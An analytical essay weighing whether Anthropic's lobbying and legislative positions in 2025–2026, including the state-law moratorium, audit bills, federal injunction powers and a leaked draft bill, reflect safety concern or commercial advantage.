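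Anthropic's political choices are the best evidence of its motive when concern for safety and concern for profit would lead to different choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that cared only about safety would support a certain bill 90 percent of the time, and one that cared only about profit would support it 60 percent of the time. Someone who began undecided and then learned that Anthropic supported the bill should raise the chance that it cares about safety from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If the profit-seeking company would support the bill only 10 percent of the time, the same news should raise the chance to 90 percent.

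A commercial motive can also take two forms. A company may want to avoid rules that hurt it, or it may want rules that hurt others. The charge against Anthropic is that it wants rules that hurt small companies. The table shows what a company would probably do if it had only one of these aims.

| Proposal | Wants safety | Wants to protect itself | Wants to burden small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt small developers | Supports, unless they can build dangerous models | Doesn't much care | Opposes |
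| Set strict standards for outside evaluators | Supports | Opposes | Supports |
| Let the government stop any covered model | Supports, with protection against abuse | Opposes | Supports if rivals would suffer more |
| Let states regulate large developers | Supports while Congress does nothing | Opposes | Doesn't much care |

Anthropic has favored exempting small developers since at least 2025, which is evidence against the last column. This evidence is not conclusive, since a company could support an exemption only because a bill without one would be hard to pass.

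### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress wanted to bar states from passing AI laws for ten years, as part of a large bill that President Trump badly wanted. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, according to two people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Amodei also argued in public that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that the freeze could leave nobody overseeing it.

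Amodei proposed a national transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that developers of the most capable models would have had to publish how they tested their models, reduced risks and decided what to release. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily.

Anthropic's relations with the White House suffered. Staff there who worked on AI came to see the company as an obstacle, Albergotti reported, and at one meeting officials complained about its lobbying and its hiring of former Biden officials. Most technology executives were trying to win the administration's favor at the time. A year later, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The think tank reposted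 his remark in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

The moratorium was not the only cause of that hostility. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon, and Amodei had annoyed the same White House staff by predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. But the company could see in 2025 that it was making enemies, and it kept opposing preemption.

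Albergotti suggested that Anthropic might also gain from opposing the moratorium, because AI researchers might see it as more principled and want to work there, and because it might be better placed under the next president. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 means that some of the political benefit may come early. He also thought Anthropic's opposition might be unnecessary, since the moratorium faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. If Anthropic agreed that it was unnecessary, it upset the White House for very little practical benefit, which is hard to explain as a plan to make money.

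A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have welcomed the moratorium. One that wanted state laws to weaken its smaller competitors might have fought it, as Sacks's accusation implies. But Amodei's alternative would have applied only to the most capable models, so it would have spared almost every small company. Complying would also have cost Anthropic almost nothing, since the company already published the required information. The case shows that Anthropic would accept political damage for its position, but not that it would accept an expensive rule.

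### Outside audits in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate considered a more expensive rule. It would have required large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over the proposal. The version Anthropic endorsed required tests every six months, so the interval evidently differed between drafts. OpenAI later endorsed a version with no such requirement.

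The fees would hardly matter to Anthropic. If each evaluation cost $5 million, three a year would come to $15 million, or about 0.02 percent of its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic sells partly on its reputation for safety, which could suffer if an evaluator published embarrassing findings shortly before a release. The version it endorsed would also have exposed it to lawsuits from the state attorney general.

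Google can afford evaluators at least as easily as Anthropic can, so the fees don't explain why the companies disagreed. Anthropic may have valued the safety benefit more. It may also have expected to do better in the audits, or already had the staff and procedures they would require, in which case the bill would have hurt its rivals more. Both explanations may be true. The bill could not easily have helped Anthropic against startups, because it was aimed at large developers. If Anthropic had a commercial reason for supporting it, that reason was to gain an advantage over OpenAI and Google.

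In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for voluntary testing, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Three days after that report, Amodei announced that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. A company can reasonably prefer one evaluator to another, and giving evaluators access like an employee's is a bigger concession than handing over a finished model. Still, the refusal is awkward for a company that wants the law to make others submit to testing, and it is consistent with wanting to choose who does the testing.

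### Objections to federal powers

The federal case is the least flattering to Anthropic and has the least evidence behind it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted political institutions to move faster and compared them to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Quartz (2026) reported that month that Anthropic was asking Congress for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous models.

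In July, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the news site Punchbowl, as relayed by the news service Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to make companies disclose the risks of their systems to the public. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions against companies.

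Neither demand amounts to opposing tests, and public disclosure would make the bill stricter. The objection to the injunction power is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stated position. When it announced its second $20 million that same month, it asked for governments to be able to slow or block a dangerous release. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic objected to how broad or permanent the power was. The account may also be unfair to the company, because people involved in stalled talks have a reason to blame someone else for the delay.

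Warren and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that executives from Anthropic and two rivals reportedly opposed a mandatory government evaluation, which may have been a more direct objection to testing. If Anthropic opposed the evaluation itself, it worked against something very similar to its own June proposal. The conflict with that proposal is much smaller if Anthropic objected only to the evaluation's length or the choice of agency.

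Anthropic had a recent reason to fear broad federal power. In June the Trump administration issued a directive that prevented foreign nationals from using the company's latest models. Cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the restriction, arguing that it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). A company that had just lost sales this way would want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power. Someone who cared only about safety could want the same check, because officials who can punish a disfavored company may do so for reasons unrelated to danger.

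The delay temporarily spared Anthropic from an agency with standing power over its products, but it also put off a law that Anthropic described as urgent. By mid-September, Senate negotiators still wanted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and preempt state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

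None of this suggests that Anthropic sought an advantage over smaller rivals. If a federal agency could stop any covered model, the smallest covered developer would have the most to lose, since it might have only one product. By resisting that power, Anthropic was protecting itself and, if the law covered them, companies such as Mistral.

### The October backlash

The leaked draft bill gave Anthropic's critics their best evidence that the company puts its own interests first, though most of those critics wanted stricter rules. Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that Anthropic had been quietly pitching the draft to lawmakers. Anthropic at first defended the bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the company's June framework and called them "sensible policies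 we believe Congress should act on".

Many of the people who objected over the following days usually agree with Anthropic about the dangers of AI. One critic Hashim links to, the New York candidate Alex Bores, objected even though the Public First network had spent more than $10 million supporting him a few months earlier.

#### What safety advocates objected to

The loudest complaint was that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry". He pointed out that under the draft, the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also have kept state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so he thought a court order would probably be harder to get than it is under existing law.

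Critics also said the draft was too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states would have lost much of their power to act, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, said that a law overriding many state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim thought the rigidity was indefensible, given that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. If Clark is right, Congress could be writing rules in 2026 for systems very different from those of 2028.

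The timing added to the anger. The FRONTIER Act dated from July, before most of the summer's accidents with AI agents were widely known. Advocates expected later bills to be stronger, but many thought the one Anthropic offered was weaker. They also feared that a weak federal law would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a better one.

Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. But he described the bill as an attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it, rather than as an attack on competitors. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, similarly thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being able to enforce them against everyone.

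These critics have their own interests. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, and AVERI would gain influence from a law that gave independent audits a serious role. As advocacy groups, both would probably complain about any compromise. Readers can still check their specific objections against the draft, and Anthropic accepted some of them.

#### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on X within days. He wrote that policymakers had wanted to know what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that his team had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wants in law.

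Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states kept more of their powers. He compared limited preemption to existing federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also gave a political reason for including it, saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not restrain regulation. Offering preemption partly to win their votes is consistent with either motive, since a sincere advocate might accept it to get a law passed and a company that disliked state laws would welcome it.

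He said a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as it can act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thought the power needed safeguards against abuse, but not a bar so high that the government never used it. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a chemical leak is an ordinary danger, while losing control of a powerful AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also took the risk of abuse seriously, but said Anthropic's choice seemed to put its business interests first.

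Amodei gave a third account on December 7, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language, that his team had gone further than intended by writing a complete document, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He had not read the text himself. He described it as short of a formal bill and said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

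These accounts are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson presented "this bill" as something Congress should act on, but by December the chief executive described it as an overlong answer to a request. The change could be an attempt to disown an unpopular document. Alternatively, the policy staff may have negotiated with Republican offices without much supervision and settled for terms that Amodei would have rejected. In that case it was careless of him not to read a bill on the subject he calls most important. Amodei has since said that he will join the lobbying himself, at the state and federal levels, so future drafts will be better evidence of what he wants.

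#### Why the draft doesn't support the charge about small rivals

A company trying to burden its rivals needs rules that are expensive to follow. Anthropic's draft would have made compliance cheaper for every covered developer, including one the size of Mistral. The draft also left out strict licensing and government approval before release, which would have been much more effective at driving out competitors.

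In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the adviser Mark Neely observes that a company drafting its own rules will usually "set the bar where the proposer can clear it". That seems true of the October draft. But a standard that Anthropic can meet shuts out small companies only if they have to meet it too. Ordinary startups would not have been covered unless the draft's coverage threshold was far lower than the one in the June framework.

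Sacks originally accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too hard on others, while the safety advocates in the backlash said it wanted rules that were too easy on itself. Both could be true if Anthropic supported strict rules for small companies and lax ones for itself, but a bill that applies the same lax rules to every covered company does not do that.

### The stock offering and the need for revenue

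Critics also argue, more specifically, that Anthropic needs regulation for financial reasons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that they had confidentially filed to go public, as CFO Dive reported. On October 2, shortly before Senator Moreno wrote to Amodei about the share sale, the conservative Washington Examiner published a business column by Doescher (2026), *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. It argued that unless Anthropic's revenue kept accelerating, the company needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly", meaning a market that a few sellers control.

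The argument is plausible because Anthropic's valuation depends on fast growth. Investors were discussing a valuation of about 42 times revenue. If in five years they will pay only 10 times revenue, a more normal price for a large and slower-growing company, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 33 percent a year just to keep its value from falling. A return of 10 percent a year for investors would require growth of about 47 percent. Free models nearly as good as Claude would make that much harder by forcing Anthropic to cut its prices. The company's slowing growth and its return to an operating loss in the third quarter add to the pressure.

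The argument is stronger for rules that restrict open-weight models than for the rest of what Anthropic has asked for. OpenAI and Google are the competitors that could take the most revenue from Anthropic, and both would survive any likely testing law. Amodei also opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, the restriction that would have protected Anthropic's prices most directly. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to avoid strict safety rules, because a delayed or blocked release could cost it a large part of a year's sales.

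The timing gives Doescher only weak support. Anthropic's first donation came in February, four months before it announced the filing. A company can plan a share sale long in advance, so the donation might still have been part of the preparations. But the sale can't explain why Amodei called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, three years earlier.

Other critics on the right think Anthropic's warnings have already backfired. Jon Decker of American Commitment, which opposes much AI regulation, wrote in *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the company was running a "regulatory capture scheme" and that its warnings had led the government to put export controls on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He quoted an unnamed Trump administration official who told Politico that people at the company were "politically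 naive".

Decker's two claims are compatible, because a scheme can fail. But a company that naively provokes the government into restricting its products is not an obvious example of a skilled manipulator. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the first half of the year from Amodei's 19,000-word essay about the dangers of AI to the White House order that shut down the company's models. If the warnings were meant to win Anthropic friendly regulation, they had produced nearly the opposite by June.

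### The critique from the left

Left-wing critics mostly want more regulation of AI companies, but they don't trust Anthropic to design it. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that money was the real reason for Anthropic and OpenAI's sudden interest in slowing down. Both companies were spending enormous sums on development, which a joint slowdown would let them cut.

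They noted that Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", which could also be a dignified way to postpone an offering investors might not want. They saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already forming a cartel by setting up a body to write their own standards. They read Amodei's remark on television that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money, although he may have meant a say in how companies use the technology. They thought Congress should stop panicking and officials should use existing laws.

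Their explanation fits some facts about a joint slowdown, but it explains less of what Anthropic has done alone. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and a 14-day waiting period that only Anthropic observes doesn't reduce its rivals' spending. Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale while OpenAI held back. A company inventing a safety crisis to hide weak finances would have had good reason to wait, because selling shares means opening its accounts to the public.

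Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, another left-leaning magazine. He thinks Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither magazine has an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but both are generally suspicious of corporate power, and that suspicion would apply to almost any large company proposing rules for its own industry.

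The left, too, worries mostly about customers, taxpayers and democratic control. It sees small competitors as one of several protections against powerful companies. A critic like Noah could therefore support the rules in Anthropic's June framework if Congress had written them independently and added tougher enforcement.

### The case for Anthropic's sincerity

Amodei's defenders say critics assume too quickly that his warnings must be a sales strategy. The newsletter writer saanyaojha says "I don't buy it" about the idea that he is protecting Anthropic's market position or slowing down competitors. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, she sees him as someone unusually close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. She praises him for taking opposing arguments seriously and admitting where he could be wrong. However, she is judging his writing, and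 its care doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

The history of Amodei's views is better evidence. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", as he wrote in November. He had no company to protect then, so he can't have invented the concern to protect it. Albergotti notes that the founders left OpenAI to build a company more focused on safety, and he didn't find it surprising that such a company would oppose a White House that wanted to develop AI faster. The founders' views could have changed once they had investors and a large payroll, but someone who thinks the warnings began as marketing has to explain why they predate the company.

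Anthropic has also made some choices that cost it money. Amodei says it has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to follow its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but some examples are public. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and it accepted a long dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Neither choice affected small competitors. Both also improved its reputation with safety-minded customers and recruits, so the net cost is hard to work out.

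The behavior of Anthropic's employees is also evidence for the safety motive. Jacob Coxon quit his job to warn the public, and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction just before Anthropic sold shares. If the company had made up the danger to persuade lawmakers, its own researchers would be unlikely to believe in it so firmly. This is stronger evidence that the staff are sincere than that the executives are, and Coxon thought the company was not living up to its beliefs.

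Some critics of the October draft gave Anthropic partial credit. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research. Neely thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing a test that courts could enforce, which he much preferred to voluntary promises. He sells advice on technology and AI governance from Sydney, so he may gain from new rules, but he has no apparent reason to favor Anthropic over its competitors.

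### Mixed motives

A company can act for both safety and profit, though the debate often treats them as alternatives. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement". A warning that AI is extremely powerful gives lawmakers a reason to be careful and investors a reason to think the product is valuable. Amodei could believe every word and still be pleased by the effect on investors.

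Anthropic's founders also believe that the company does more good when it succeeds, because a leader has more influence over the industry. On that view, protecting the company's revenue helps protect the world, which makes self-deception easy. An executive choosing between two safety rules, one of which would badly hurt the company, can tell himself that the other is also better for safety, since a weaker Anthropic would leave the field to less careful developers. He wouldn't have to lie, and outsiders would see a company that sincerely supports every safety rule except the ones that would hurt it most.

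In the federal case, Anthropic wanted testing, disclosure and the power to block models, but reportedly objected when a particular agency was about to get lasting power over it. The people involved can also have different motives. A researcher may want the strictest possible law, a lobbyist may want a bill that can pass, and an investor may want the shares to rise. "Anthropic's motive" is shorthand for whichever of these prevailed on a given day, which may partly explain why a spokesperson, Cimino and Amodei described the same draft differently.

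### Judging a rule apart from its sponsor

Lawmakers can decide on a bill without settling the question of motive. A law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue exempts them whatever its sponsor's motives. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged the Great American AI Act by its text. He called it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

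Motive matters more where outsiders can't check what a company tells them. Suppose Anthropic says that a certain test is impractical, or that no model below 10^25 FLOP is dangerous. Congress has few experts and may have to rely on the company's word, so it should ask who would gain if the claim were wrong. Motive also matters for decisions that a bill puts off, such as who updates the coverage threshold or approves evaluators, because a company with a stake in them will still be lobbying after the public has stopped paying attention.

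Neely asks whether governments are comfortable letting a company write the first draft of its own liability test. Critics can reasonably object to this arrangement even if they think Anthropic is honest, since the first draft sets the numbers that everyone else argues about. Congressional staff or an independent body could write the draft instead, and ask Cohere, Mistral and a few startups for comments before fixing the numbers.
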